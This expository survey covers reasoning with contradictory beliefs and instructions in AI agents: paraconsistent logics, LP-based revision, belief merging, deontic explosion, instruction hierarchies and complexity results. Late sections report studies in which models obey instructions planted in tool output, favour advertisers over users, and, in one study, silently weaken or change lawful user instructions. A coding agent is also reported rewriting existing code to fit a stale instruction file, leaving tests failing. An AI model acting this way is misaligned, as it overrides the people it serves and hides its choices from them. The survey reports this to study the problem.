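The agent can assume that a statement is not a glut until something shows otherwise. Priest's minimally inconsistent LP does this by considering only assignments with no avoidable gluts. *A survey of paraconsistent logics* (2011) describes this logic as based on a preference among interpretations. If the agent adds the two statements about room 1 and room 2 to {d, not-d, p}, the only unavoidable glut is d, so it can conclude that room 2 is free.

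Adaptive logics, which Diderik Batens pioneered, apply the same assumption step by step. Suppose the agent has these premises:

- the door is locked
- the door is unlocked or Ben has the key
- the caretaker is on duty
- if the caretaker is on duty, the door is unlocked

The agent infers from the first two premises that Ben has the key, provided that d is not a glut. It then infers d from the last two, finds that d conflicts with the first premise, and withdraws the conclusion about the key. It received no new information between the two steps and only drew more conclusions from the same premises. An agent that runs out of time after the first step will therefore act on a conclusion it would have withdrawn with more time. Batens (2001) proved that Rescher and Manor's methods are adaptive logics, so the two ways of avoiding explosion are more closely related than they seem.

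The logics of formal inconsistency, from Newton da Costa's tradition in Brazil, let an agent explicitly mark a statement d as consistent, written con(d). The premises d and not-d alone don't imply every statement, but they do when con(d) is added. Adding con(d) also makes disjunctive syllogism, the inference from "d or x" and not-d to x, valid again. If d is the true side of "d or x", then con(d), d and not-d imply x, and if x is the true side, x already holds. An agent that marks d as consistent and then receives reports of both d and not-d can derive every statement, so it needs to be able to withdraw marks too.

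Hunter and Nuseibeh (1995), in *Managing Inconsistent Specifications*, use quasi-classical logic, which keeps disjunctive syllogism but restricts the step from d to "d or x". An agent may take that step only at the end of a derivation, so it can't then combine the result with not-d to derive x. If "d or x" is a premise, though, the agent may use it freely. The restriction could therefore fail in an agent that saves its conclusions to memory. If the agent derives "d or x" from d and stores it, it can later treat the statement as a premise and combine it with not-d to derive x. Hunter and Nuseibeh also label premises and carry the labels through to conclusions, which would show that "d or x" came from d, as long as the agent stores the labels too.

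### Whether an agent can act on a glut

Aristotle objected that people who claim to accept contradictions don't act as if they do, since they walk around a well instead of into it. The booking agent has a similar problem. Suppose it follows two rules: book the room if the door is unlocked, and look for another room if the door is locked. If a rule only requires its condition to be "at least true", a glut about the door triggers both rules. If a rule requires the value T, the glut triggers neither, and the agent acts as if it had no information about the door.

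The agent can still act on everything else. It can tell the speaker that the projector works and choose a room that doesn't depend on the disputed door. It also has to inquire differently about a glut than about a gap, because with a glut it can ask the two colleagues when they were last at the door, but with a gap it first has to find someone who knows.

If the agent has to decide about this room, it needs information that the truth values don't contain. Suppose arriving at a locked door is ten times as bad as moving to another room. The agent should then book the room only if the chance that the door is locked is below 10%. But d has the value B whether nine colleagues say the door is unlocked and one says it is locked, or the other way round. So an agent can act while it has a glut, but to act on the disputed statement it has to go back to the sources and settle the question at least provisionally.

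### Revising in LP

An agent that keeps a contradiction still has to revise its other beliefs. Schwind and colleagues consider an agent that believes p, not-p, q and r, and then learns not-q. For example, it may have conflicting reports about the projector (p) and believe that the caretaker is on duty (q) and the heating is on (r). It then learns that the caretaker is off duty. This doesn't affect the reports about the projector, so the natural result is p, not-p, not-q and r.

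Classical revision can't produce this. R3 requires the result to be consistent because not-q is consistent, so the agent has to remove the conflict about the projector without any evidence about it. It may also lose its belief about the heating. All contradictions are classically equivalent, so R4 requires the agent to react exactly as it would if it had believed not-r.

Using the same postulates with LP causes the opposite problem. Let three characters give the values of p, q and r, with 1 for true only, 0 for false only and B for both. Every statement is at least true in the world BBB, so any two statements are consistent together. R2 therefore always applies and requires the agent to just add the new statement. The result is BB1. The agent has just learned that the caretaker is off duty, but now has a conflict about that too.

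Weakening R2 doesn't help if R5 and R6 stay. Suppose we require only that learning a logical truth, written ⊤, changes nothing. Then:

k ∘ s ≡ k ∘ (⊤ and s) ≡ (k ∘ ⊤) and s ≡ k and s

The middle step combines R5 and R6, whose consistency condition LP always meets. So revision again amounts to adding the new statement.

Schwind and colleagues trace the problem to expansion. The agent's beliefs are at least true in B11, BB1, B1B and BBB, but the last three qualify only because changing a value to B never makes a statement false. They call B11, the most classical of these worlds, representative. Other beliefs can have several representative worlds. Their new expansion keeps only the representative worlds where the new statement is at least true. If there are none, the expansion is inconclusive. Here, not-q is false in B11, so expansion is inconclusive and the agent has to revise.

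The new postulates are R1, R2 and R4 to R6 with this expansion in place of adding a statement by "and", and with "conclusive" in place of "consistent". An operator satisfies them exactly when it ranks the LP worlds, with the representative ones at the top, and picks the highest-ranked worlds where the new statement is at least true. As in classical revision, a distance can supply the ranking. Suppose that changing a value between true and false costs 1, and changing a true or false value to B costs c:

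| World (p, q, r) | Change from B11 | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| B01 | q becomes false | 1 |
| BB1 | q becomes a glut | c |
| 101 or 001 | q becomes false and the conflict about p disappears | More than 1 |

If c is greater than 1, the agent moves to B01, which is the natural result. If c equals 1, B01 and BB1 tie, but the result is the same because every statement that is at least true in B01 is also at least true in BB1. The agent ends up at BB1 only if c is less than 1.

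A higher c makes the agent more willing to change its mind to avoid gluts. In one of their examples, with twelve basic statements that are all initially false, the new information allows several outcomes, including one with three reversals and two gluts and one with seven reversals and no gluts. At c = 1 their totals are 5 and 7, so the first is better because its total is lower. At c = 2 both totals are 7. Once c exceeds the number of basic statements, the agent accepts a glut only if it can't avoid one.

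These operators can't resolve the agent's conflict about the projector. If it learns p from a third colleague, p is already at least true in B11, so expansion is conclusive and nothing changes. With the distances above, no other message helps either. If a world that settles p makes the message at least true, so does the same world with p as a glut, which is closer to B11. The agent would have to learn that p is true and not a glut, which LP can't express. Da Costa's con(p) can express this, but Schwind and colleagues know of only two earlier characterizations of revision for logics with such a mark, and both cover just the basic postulates.

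The operators can also create a conflict where there was none. The booking agent's beliefs d, p and the rule are consistent, and so is the message not-u. The representative worlds of those beliefs, written as the values of d, p and u in that order, are 111, B10 and 1B0. The new expansion keeps the last two, so the agent believes not-u but has a glut about the door or the projector. Schwind and colleagues give a similar example and find the result sensible. They also show that one can extend any classical revision operator to LP without changing its results for consistent beliefs, if one first rewrites those beliefs as a list of the classical worlds they allow.

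*A logic for reasoning with inconsistent knowledge* (2024) revises beliefs by adding the new statement to the premises and ranking it as more reliable than all the others. This form of revision satisfies the closure, success and extensionality postulates. The postulates that compare revision with expansion fail because the logic has no expansion.

### A language model as a source of truth values

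In *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2026) use a language model to supply the truth values of basic statements. They ask the model separately whether it can verify a claim and whether it can refute it. The claim is a glut if the model can do both and a gap if it can do neither.

The test used 800 question-and-answer pairs, half with correct answers, from two benchmarks of factual knowledge, GPQA and SimpleQA. Six models from 2024 and 2025 judged the pairs. Their scores were measured in macro-F1, which combines the share of a model's verdicts that are right with the share of cases it correctly identifies, averaged over true and false claims. Asking both questions raised macro-F1 by about 6 points on average over asking for a single verdict. But the models then gave a definite verdict on only about 54% of the pairs,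 and the method used about twice as many tokens.

The comparison gives the two-question method an advantage, because its score leaves out the pairs on which a model was conflicted or ignorant, while the single-verdict score includes every pair. Allen and colleagues attribute the gain to abstaining on hard cases. A fairer test would also let the single-verdict models skip the 46% of pairs on which they are least certain.

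The gluts also depended heavily on the model. In one breakdown of the SimpleQA results, GPT models both verified and refuted 59% of the claims and almost always did at least one. Claude models did both for about 20% and neither for about 30%. Since the claims were the same, many gluts probably reflect how readily a model agrees when asked to verify or refute a claim, rather than a real conflict in what it learned.

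Allen and colleagues also built a reasoner that uses these values. It stores the first value the model gives each statement so that values stay fixed during a proof. They prove that the logic remains sound and complete when a language model supplies the values, but this doesn't guarantee that the values themselves are correct.

One test of the reasoner used a medication knowledge base of 28 rules and 200 facts, with some deliberately false rules, such as that benzodiazepines are not addictive. The program inferred 712 further statements and queried GPT-4o about each. It found 92 gluts, including 25 for opioids that the rules classed as non-addictive and 11 for beta-blockers that they classed as safe in asthma. The conflicts stayed local, and the knowledge base as a whole remained satisfiable. Aspirin's safety for the heart was a gap, which fits the mixed medical evidence.

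The demonstration shows that the method can catch planted errors, but not how many it would find in a real medical database. A classical program could also have derived simple facts from rules like "every opioid is non-addictive" without explosion. The weaker logic matters when the program tests what follows from the whole collection. Identifying a glut doesn't correct the error. The statement that Valium is non-addictive remains at least true in the knowledge base, so a program that checks only whether a statement is supported could recommend the drug to someone with a history of addiction.

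### Repairing at once or waiting

Repairing a contradiction as soon as it appears has practical advantages. The two colleagues can still be reached and probably remember when they tried the door. Each unresolved glut also blocks inferences that use the disputed statement, and every independent conflict doubles the number of maximal consistent subsets. In agents built on language models, a search can return both sides of a stored conflict, as when Kumiho returned both blue and black as a user's favorite color, and the model then has to choose between them.

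Benferhat and colleagues object that there are usually several ways to restore consistency, with different results, and that repair discards information the agent can't get back. Suppose each report about the door is independently right 70% of the time, and the first two disagree. An agent that keeps both and lets a third report break the tie is right 70% of the time. An agent that deletes one of the first two at random, and again deletes one at random if the third disagrees with the one it kept, is right only 60% of the time. Further reports make the agent that keeps everything more accurate, as in the jury theorem, while an agent that always believes the latest report stays at 70%.

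This is an argument against deleting evidence, and an agent can settle a question without deleting any. *Relevance Sensitive Non-Monotonic Inference on Belief Sequences* describes a method in which revision only appends each new statement to a sequence. To answer a question, the agent selects a consistent part of the sequence and reasons from that. The method guarantees that each answer is consistent, but not that all the answers are consistent with each other. For the booking agent, this seems better than deleting a report immediately or tolerating the contradiction indefinitely. The agent can leave the conflict about the door unresolved until a booking depends on it, and then decide using every report it has received.

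Hunter and Nuseibeh likewise hold that an inconsistency should lead to some action, but not necessarily to its removal. In their example from software design, one developer specifies that a cashier has exactly one terminal and another specifies exactly two. While the developers negotiate, the team can keep working with what both specifications imply, that a cashier has at least one terminal. Physicists also reasoned with an inconsistent theory when they used Niels Bohr's model of the atom. The theory assumed that orbiting electrons radiate no energy, but it also included Maxwell's equations, which imply that they must. Physicists still used it to make useful predictions, without inferring arbitrary conclusions from the contradiction.

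Some contradictions may not be worth repairing. In the paradox of the preface, an author believes every claim in a carefully researched book, but also believes that the book contains a mistake, as nearly all long books do. These beliefs can't all be true, yet each is well supported. An agent with ten thousand well-checked records is in the same position. To become consistent without finding the error, it would have to delete a record it has good reason to believe or conclude that its memory contains no mistakes.

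## Contradictory instructions

If Ana wants a meeting in the afternoon and Ben wants it in the morning, their requests conflict, but neither of them has made a mistake. Theories of belief change are based on assumptions about beliefs, and only some of those assumptions hold for instructions.

### Which premises carry over

Instructions are neither true nor false, but one can use satisfaction in place of truth and rank worlds by preference instead of plausibility. In *Disjunctive Merging*, Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis define their operators this way for goals as well as beliefs, with a person's goals picking out the worlds that the person likes best. Logical consequence still causes trouble. The philosopher Alf Ross pointed out in 1941 that anyone who posts a letter also satisfies "post the letter or burn it". If "post the letter" implies this second instruction, an agent that saves the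 second and forgets the first may burn the letter.

Unlike factual reports, instructions can conflict without any of them being mistaken. The jury theorem therefore doesn't apply to them, because there is no true answer for a majority to find. Copying also affects the two differently. A forwarded report adds no evidence, but if Ben adopts Ana's wish for an afternoon meeting, two people now want the afternoon.

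**A rejected instruction can still create obligations.** In *Ethical Consistency* (1965), Bernard Williams argued that conflicting obligations are more like conflicting desires than conflicting beliefs. A belief can simply be dropped once it turns out to be false, but someone who breaks one promise to keep another still owes the person they let down an explanation, and perhaps more. An agent that turns down Ben's request should likewise tell him and look for another way to help, which it can't do if it deletes every instruction it rejects.

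**New items deserve priority.** The argument for giving new observations priority was that they are better evidence than memories. New instructions deserve priority because people can withdraw what they asked for, so Ana's later messages take priority over her own earlier ones but not over Ben's. Lawyers have separate maxims for the two cases: a later law prevails over an earlier one, and a higher law over a lower one. When the maxims conflict, the higher law usually prevails.

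### Deontic explosion

In deontic logic, the logic of obligation, O(a) means "a is obligatory". Unlike the instruction "order catering", the statement "it is obligatory to order catering" can be true or false, because it describes which instructions are in force. In standard deontic logic, O(a) is true if a is true in every ideal world, meaning every world where all obligations are met.

Suppose the manager tells the agent to order catering (c) and the director tells it not to. Let x be any other action, such as cancelling every meeting in the building. Then:

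1. O(c) and O(not-c).
2. O(c and not-c), because obligations combine. This principle is aggregation.
3. O(x), because whatever an obligation implies is obligatory too, and a contradiction implies everything. This principle is inheritance.

This result is called deontic explosion. No possible world satisfies both orders, so there are no ideal worlds, and x is trivially true in every ideal world. Standard deontic logic also has an axiom that c and not-c are never both obligatory, which line 1 alone contradicts. Dropping that axiom doesn't prevent the explosion, because the three lines above don't use it.

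Conflict-tolerant deontic logics weaken aggregation or inheritance. Dropping aggregation altogether blocks line 2, but it also blocks useful reasoning. For example, an agent ordered to book room 1 or room 2, and also ordered not to book room 1, has to combine the two orders to conclude that it should book room 2.

Combining only mutually consistent obligations isn't enough either, because a version of C. I. Lewis's argument still applies. By inheritance, O(c) gives O(c or x). This is consistent with O(not-c), so the two combine to imply O(x).

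Bas van Fraassen's 1973 approach avoids the trick by testing the original instructions for consistency instead of the derived ones. An action is obligatory if it follows from some consistent set of instructions. Catering is then both obligatory and forbidden, and booking room 2 is obligatory, but x is not. This is Rescher and Manor's permissive rule applied to instructions. John Horty also studied the cautious version, under which an action must follow from every maximal consistent set, so the agent has no obligation about catering either way. Lou Goble restricts inheritance instead. In his logics, an obligation passes to its consequences only if nothing forbids the original action, so O(c) no longer implies O(c or x).

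These logics keep the dispute about catering from affecting the choice of room, but they don't determine whether to order the food.

### A worked case

To decide what to do, the agent can use the operations from earlier sections. Three digits describe a booking: whether it is in the morning, whether it has catering and whether it has a video link. The operator, the company that runs the agent, has a standing rule against catering in the morning, which excludes 110 and 111. Three messages then arrive:

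1. Ana asks for an afternoon meeting with catering and video (011).
2. Ben, who has the same rank, asks for a morning meeting with video and no catering (101).
3. Ana writes again to ask for the morning after all, still with catering.

The standing rule is an integrity constraint, and the third message revises Ana's own request from 011 to 111. Ana and Ben are equals, so the agent merges their requests. The table gives Hamming distances for the six permitted bookings:

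| Booking | Ana at first (011) | Ben (101) | Sum | Ana after correction (111) | Ben (101) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 001 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 010 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 011 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 100 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 101 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Three bookings tie under the sum before the correction, but afterward 101 is the clear winner. That booking gives Ana the morning and the video link but no catering, and the agent should tell her why.

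"Latest wins" selects 101 after the second message, just because Ben wrote after Ana, and 111 after the third, which breaks the operator's rule. "Highest rank wins" correctly excludes 111, but it can't choose among the six remaining bookings, since Ana and Ben have the same rank. The two policies contradict each other whenever a lower-ranked person sends a later message that conflicts with a higher-ranked rule. Rank seems the better guide here, unless the rule is out of date. If the kitchen now opens at eight and nobody has told the agent, Ana's message may be based on newer information than the rule.

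Revising before merging also matters. If the agent treated Ana's two messages as separate sources, 011 and 101 would tie at 3, and the afternoon would still be a candidate although both users now want the morning.

### When a compromise does harm

Before the correction, Gmax would have broken the three-way tie in favor of 001, an afternoon meeting with video and no catering. Neither user asked for that combination, but each gets two of their three wishes. Everaere and colleagues describe a similar compromise. John wants sushi and then a movie, Mary wants risotto and then the theater, and they could settle on sushi and the theater.

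Their other example is of doctors who propose different treatments, where mixing the prescriptions could harm the patient. Suppose one doctor prescribes drug A without B, and the other prescribes B without A. Gmax with Hamming distance selects giving both drugs or neither, because both options differ from each prescription on only one point. Adding the constraint that the patient must never take both drugs leaves only the option of giving neither, which both doctors oppose.

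The disjunction property excludes such results. It requires every selected world to be one that some source proposed, provided the constraint permits at least one such world. Everaere and colleagues prove that the property is equivalent to a form of unanimity in which the result rules out any world that every source rules out. They also show that it is independent of the IC postulates, so an operator can satisfy all the postulates and still select a world that no source proposed, even when the constraint permits a proposed one.

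Quota operators have the property. They select every permitted world that enough sources accept, where "enough" may be a fixed number, a percentage or as many as possible. The last version would leave the two prescriptions tied, so someone would have to choose between them.

The property is worth requiring when each proposal works only as a whole, as a treatment or a software design does. When the parts are independent, as with dinner and a show, requiring it rules out good compromises. A merging operator can't distinguish the two cases from the proposals alone, so whoever sets up the agent has to specify which one applies.

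### Changing the rules themselves

The operator may also change its standing rule. In *AGM Contraction and Revision of Rules* (2016), Boella, Pigozzi and van der Torre represent a rule as a pair (a, x), meaning that x is required when a holds. They replace classical consequence with input/output logics, which determine what a set of rules requires in a given situation. Hansson's results on contracting belief bases largely carry over to lists of rules, but the AGM postulates for closed sets carry over less well, and the recovery postulate is the main difficulty.

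Suppose the operator exempts Fridays from its ban on morning catering. If the agent's list contains only the general ban, the agent has to delete it, which also lifts the ban on every other day. A set of rules closed under logical consequence also contains "no catering on mornings other than Friday", which the agent can keep. If the operator then cancels the exemption and restores the Friday ban, the recovery postulate requires the general ban to return.

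The ban on catering does return if the logic allows reasoning by cases, because a rule forbids catering whether or not it is Friday. The simplest input/output logic doesn't allow this, and Boella and colleagues show that recovery can't be satisfied in that logic. The agent would hold one ban for Fridays and another for other days, and neither would apply if the agent didn't know whether it was Friday.

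An agent can revise its rules by adapting the Levi identity. It first withdraws whatever requires the opposite of the new rule, then adds the new rule. Legal systems also distinguish between two ways of removing a rule, which belief contraction does not. A legislature can end a rule from today onward, which leaves earlier decisions in place, or annul it, which may reopen them. If the operator annulled its catering ban, the agent would have to go back to Ana about its earlier decision.

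### OpenAI's chain of command

Some AI developers publish the order in which their models should obey instructions. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) assigns each instruction to one of five levels:

| Level | Where the instructions come from |
|---|---|
| Root | Fixed rules in the Spec, which nobody can override in a conversation |
| System | OpenAI, through the Spec or through messages to the model |
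| Developer | Businesses that build products on the model, and some defaults in the Spec |
| User | People who use those products, and some defaults in the Spec |
| Guideline | Weak defaults in the Spec, which context alone can override |

For example, a request to talk like a realistic pirate is enough to lift the guideline against swearing. Tool outputs and quoted text have no authority unless a higher-level instruction gives them some.

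The model is supposed to collect all the instructions that might apply, then discard those that conflict with the wording or intent of a higher-level instruction, those that a later message at the same level supersedes, and those that are probably mistaken. In the worked case, these rules also lead to 101 after Ana's correction. Read literally, though, they would cancel Ana's request after Ben's first message, although she hadn't withdrawn it. Letting later messages supersede earlier ones makes sense for one person who changes her mind, but less so for two people who share an agent.

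If two root principles conflict, the Spec tells the model to default to inaction. Most root rules are prohibitions, and doing nothing satisfies any number of prohibitions at once. The default is less helpful if one of the principles requires the model to act.

OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values in October 2026, but Mowshowitz (2026) compared the versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the chain of command "fundamentally unchanged". OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the document, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives several reasons, including that training can't cover every situation and that a model may do the right thing in training for unintended reasons.

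An order of authority determines whose instruction prevails, but the result may not serve the user's interests. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested models in situations where a company's advertising income conflicted with the user's welfare, and most models favored the company in many of them. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended a sponsored product that cost almost twice as much in 83% of cases. An agent that treats every operator instruction as a constraint would also favor the company, so users need some protection that operators can't override.

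### How models handle conflicting instructions

Researchers proposed training models on an explicit instruction hierarchy in 2024, and several newer tests measure how well models follow one. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts and 365 controls without a conflict. In one group, the user's request conflicts with the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions. For instance, the system prompt forbids the word "example" and the user asks for a couple of examples. In the other group, a tool returns text containing an instruction the user never gave, such as a product description with an instruction to switch languages.

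| Average compliance with the higher-ranked side | System prompt over user | User over tool output |
|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 96.6% | 98.3% |
| All conflicts | 84.6% | 69.6% |
| Conflicts with the plainest wording | 78.3% | 63.4% |
| With a short added warning | 93.2% | 69.3% |
| With the strictest wording | 85.0% | 76.2% |

The models scored high without a conflict, which shows that they could usually do the task, so most of the drop comes from the conflict. At the level where the score fell from 93.2% to 85.0%, the model also had to give a prescribed refusal to pass, so the fall doesn't show that strict wording makes models perform worse.

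Compliance varied widely around these averages. GPT 5.4 complied in about 98% of cases overall and Qwen 3 235B in 33%. Grok 4.20 followed the system prompt over the user 93% of the time, but followed the user over tool output only 61% of the time. Models also refused dangerous instructions more often than minor ones. They resisted attempts to make them disclose information 80% of the time, but kept to the right language or format only half the time. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every planted instruction, so the weakness isn't inherent to language models.

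*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tested eight models on conflicting instructions about format, wording and style. Some models favored the system prompt, some favored the user, and others showed no preference for either channel. Llama-3.1-8B usually followed the user, but its internal activations predicted which instruction it would follow. Adjusting those activations raised its compliance with the system prompt from 13% to 53%. The adjustment was tested on only four conflicts in one model, but the result suggests that a model can represent a conflict internally and still resolve it the wrong way.

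Models that grade other models' answers make a similar mistake. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) found that when the system prompt and the user disagreed, most judge models did significantly worse than chance, because they preferred answers that obeyed the user. Training with such a judge could reward a model for obeying the user over the system prompt.

A model that does respect rank can still follow an outdated rule. Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 programming projects whose instruction files asked for one convention while the existing code used another. Two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI, added a feature to each project. The agents followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs and followed the file anyway. Codex CLI changed the existing code to fit the file in 20 of its 80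 runs, and 17 of those runs ended with the project's tests failing. Wu argues that the agents favored the file because it reached the model as an instruction, while the code reached it only as tool output, which models learn to rank lower.

The opposite question is whether a person's latest instruction should always replace their earlier one. *The lighthouse* (EshAlora, 2026) reports an informal test in which a user told 19 models to end every reply with a fixed line, even if the user later asked them to stop. When the user did ask, 13 refused. Under a "latest wins" policy, the other six were right, but the user had explicitly tried to rule out that policy. Each model was run only about once, so the counts mean little.

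### Asking for clarification

All the operations above work with the messages the agent already has, but the agent can also get new ones by asking a question. Suppose a wrong booking wastes an hour of people's time, and a question that would settle the matter takes two minutes. Asking is then worthwhile if the chance of guessing wrong is above one in thirty, as it almost certainly is when three bookings are tied.

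By asking, the agent may also learn that the conflict is only apparent. Ana may have asked for the afternoon only because she thought Ben was busy in the morning. The agent has to ask both of them, because asking only one would let that person decide. If both insist, it still needs a merging rule or someone with the authority to decide. If nobody answers in time, it can take a step that is easy to reverse, such as holding a room for both times.

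People can also settle a conflict in advance. Wu added one sentence to the user's instruction file, giving the existing code precedence over the project's instruction file. The share of choices that followed the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%, and every project passed its tests.

When an agent resolves a conflict without telling the user, the user has no chance to correct it. *I Know Better Than You* (AlShikh, 2026) tested 15 models on 145 clear and lawful business tasks, such as drafting payment terms that the parties had already negotiated, in which the instruction conflicted only with the model's own judgment. Claude Opus 5.5 weakened or changed the instruction without mentioning it in 42.8% of tasks and Claude Fable 5.2 in 29.7%, against an average of 5.8% for the other 13 models. When AlShikh challenged 65 of the Claude models' changes, the models admitted to substituting their own judgment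 in about three quarters of cases, but a user would have had to notice the change before challenging it.

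## How hard the operations are to compute

Three basic statements give eight worlds, few enough to list by hand. Thirty give more than a billion, and 300 give more worlds than there are atoms in the observable universe. An agent with a realistic memory therefore has to revise its beliefs without checking each world. How hard this is depends on the operator, and sometimes on details that make no difference in small examples.

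### Counting satisfiability questions

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Satisfiability is the question of whether a statement is true in at least one world. Checking whether a statement is true in a given world is easy, but nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for satisfiability. Classical inference is equally hard, because k implies x exactly when "k and not-x" is unsatisfiable.

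Revision and merging usually take more than one such question. Researchers classify problems by the satisfiability questions that an algorithm needs if it does all its other work in polynomial time:

| Class | What the algorithm may do |
|---|---|
| NP | Ask one question and accept if the answer is yes |
| coNP | Ask one question and accept if the answer is no |
| BH₂ | Ask two questions and accept if the answers are yes and no, in that order |
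| Θ₂ᵖ | Ask a number of questions that grows like the logarithm of the input's length |
| Δ₂ᵖ | Ask a number of questions that grows like a power of the input's length |
| Σ₂ᵖ | Accept if there is a candidate for which a question has the answer no |
| Π₂ᵖ | Accept if there is no such candidate |

NP and coNP form the first level of the polynomial hierarchy, and Σ₂ᵖ and Π₂ᵖ form the second. BH₂, Θ₂ᵖ and Δ₂ᵖ lie in between. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. Nobody has proved that any two of these classes differ, but nearly all specialists think they do.

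The standard problem for revision is to decide, given statements k, s and x, whether x follows from k ∘ s. For merging, the input is a profile, a constraint and x, and the problem is to decide whether x follows from the result of merging the profile under the constraint.

Konieczny and colleagues prove that if a merging operator satisfies IC1 and IC2, this problem is at least as hard as anything in BH₂. Suppose someone wants to know whether a is satisfiable and b is not, where a and b have no basic statement in common. Let y be a new basic statement, and let one source report "a or y" and another "a or not-y". The agent then believes "a and not-b" exactly when a is satisfiable and b is not. If a is satisfiable, the two reports together amount to a, so by IC2 the agent believes a and its consequences, which include "a and not-b" exactly when b is unsatisfiable. If a is unsatisfiable, "a and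 not-b" is a contradiction, and IC1 prevents the agent from believing it.

A similar result holds for revision. Almeida and Casals are therefore slightly too optimistic when they describe AGM revision as generally coNP-complete.

### Results for each operator

Eiter and Gottlob studied the problem for several revision operators in *On the Complexity of Propositional Knowledge Base Revision, Updates, and Counterfactuals* (1992). *Do Hard SAT-Related Reasoning Tasks Become Easier in the Krom Fragment?* (Creignou, Pichler and Woltran, 2017) restates their results for Dalal's operator and for one that Satoh proposed in 1988. Satoh's operator compares the sets of statements that change instead of counting them, and it rejects a change only if just part of it would have been enough.

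Belief bases are the subject of Nebel (1992), in *Syntax-Based Approaches to Belief Revision*. For series of revisions, there are results by Eiter and Gottlob (1993), in *The Complexity of Nested Counterfactuals and Iterated Knowledge Base Revisions*, and by Liberatore (2024), in *Can we forget how we learned?*

| Problem | Complexity | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Dalal's revision | Θ₂ᵖ-complete | Eiter and Gottlob |
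| Satoh's revision | Π₂ᵖ-complete | Eiter and Gottlob |
| Full-meet revision | In Δ₂ᵖ | Nebel |
| Base revision that accepts what every maximal consistent part supports | Π₂ᵖ-complete | Nebel |
| The same, if no two entries are equally important | In Δ₂ᵖ | Nebel |
| Merging with the Hamming sum | Θ₂ᵖ-complete | Konieczny and colleagues |
| Merging with Hamming Gmax or a weighted sum | Δ₂ᵖ-complete | Konieczny and colleagues |
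| What the agent would believe after a series of revisions | Π₂ᵖ-complete | Eiter and Gottlob |
| Whether the first of several lexicographic revisions is redundant | coNP-complete | Liberatore |

The problem for a series of revisions becomes much harder if the question can also contain a negated step, as in "after learning s, the agent would not come to believe x on learning t". It is then complete for PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

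### Finding the minimum distance

Dalal's operator keeps the s-worlds at the smallest Hamming distance from k. With n basic statements, this distance is between 0 and n. For any number m, an algorithm can ask whether some k-world and some s-world differ on at most m statements. This is a single satisfiability question about a longer formula, which contains a second copy of every basic statement and a counter for the differences. The algorithm proceeds by binary search:

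1. Ask the question for an m near the middle of the range. If the answer is yes, the minimum is m or less, and if it is no, the minimum is greater than m.
2. Repeat with the remaining range until only one value is left, and call it m.
3. Ask whether some s-world where x is false lies within distance m of a k-world. If the answer is no, x follows.

The booking agent, with the rule fixed, starts from 111 and learns not-u, so the minimum distance is between 0 and 3. The answer for m = 1 is no, because the only world that close where u is false is 110, which breaks the rule. The answer for m = 2 is yes, so the minimum is 2. To decide whether to keep believing p, the agent checks whether p is false in any permitted world at that distance. It is false in 100, so p doesn't follow. The agent still believes "d or p", because that is false only in 000, which is at distance 3.

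With 1,000 basic statements, ten questions determine the distance and an eleventh settles x. Doubling the number of statements adds only one question.

The same search works for merging. With 50 sources and 1,000 statements, the Hamming sum is at most 50,000, so 16 questions are enough to find the minimum. Computing Gmax means minimizing the largest distance, then the next largest, and so on, which takes up to ten questions for each source. A weighted sum can also need many questions, because large weights greatly widen the range of possible totals.

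These bounds assume that the distance between two worlds is easy to compute. Konieczny and colleagues mention a distance that probably isn't, the smallest number of actions that would turn one world into the other.

Binary search doesn't work for Satoh's operator because there is no single number to look for. In the meeting-room case, the agent can change either p and u or d and u, and neither set contains the other. Larger problems can have exponentially many minimal sets. To show that x doesn't follow, an algorithm has to guess a k-world and an s-world where x is false, then check that no other pair of a k-world and an s-world differs on only some of the variables on which the guessed pair differs.

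Update is similarly hard because each world of K has its own closest s-worlds. An algorithm can guess a world of K and an s-world where x is false, then check whether another s-world is closer to that world of K. Update with such distances is therefore in Π₂ᵖ. *The Complexity of Belief Update* (Liberatore, 1997) analyzes several later update operators meant to correct the drawbacks of Winslett's original one.

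Base revision is hard to compute because a base can have a very large number of maximal consistent parts. A base that contains 30 basic statements and their negations has more than a billion such parts. Nebel shows that ranking the entries in priority classes doesn't make the problem harder, and makes it easier only if every class has just one entry. In that case, the algorithm goes through the entries from most to least important and keeps each one that is consistent with the message and the entries already kept. If the booking agent ranks the rule first, p second and d third, and then learns not-u, it keeps the rule and p and drops d. This takes one consistency check for each entry and one more for x. But the agent has to rank p above d or d above p, even if it has no evidence for either ranking.

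### How long the result can be

The revised beliefs may also take up too much space. Suppose an agent manages 20 rooms and believes that every door is unlocked and every projector works. It then learns that no room has both an unlocked door and a working projector. It has to give up one of the two beliefs for each room, so there are about a million maximal consistent parts. Nebel's general formula for the revised beliefs joins all of these parts with "or". In this case, a much shorter formula is equivalent, namely that in each room either the door is unlocked or the projector works, but not both.

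Cadoli, Donini and colleagues (2000), in *Space Efficiency of Propositional Knowledge Representation Formalisms*, report that for most revision operators, the length of the shortest formula for the result can grow faster than any polynomial. The proofs assume that the polynomial hierarchy doesn't collapse, meaning that its levels are all different.

An agent can avoid the problem by storing k and s separately and computing each answer when it needs one. With Dalal's operator, it can also write the result compactly if it allows extra basic statements. Once it knows the minimum distance m, it can describe the revised beliefs in polynomial space using the formula from the binary search, which includes a second copy of every statement.

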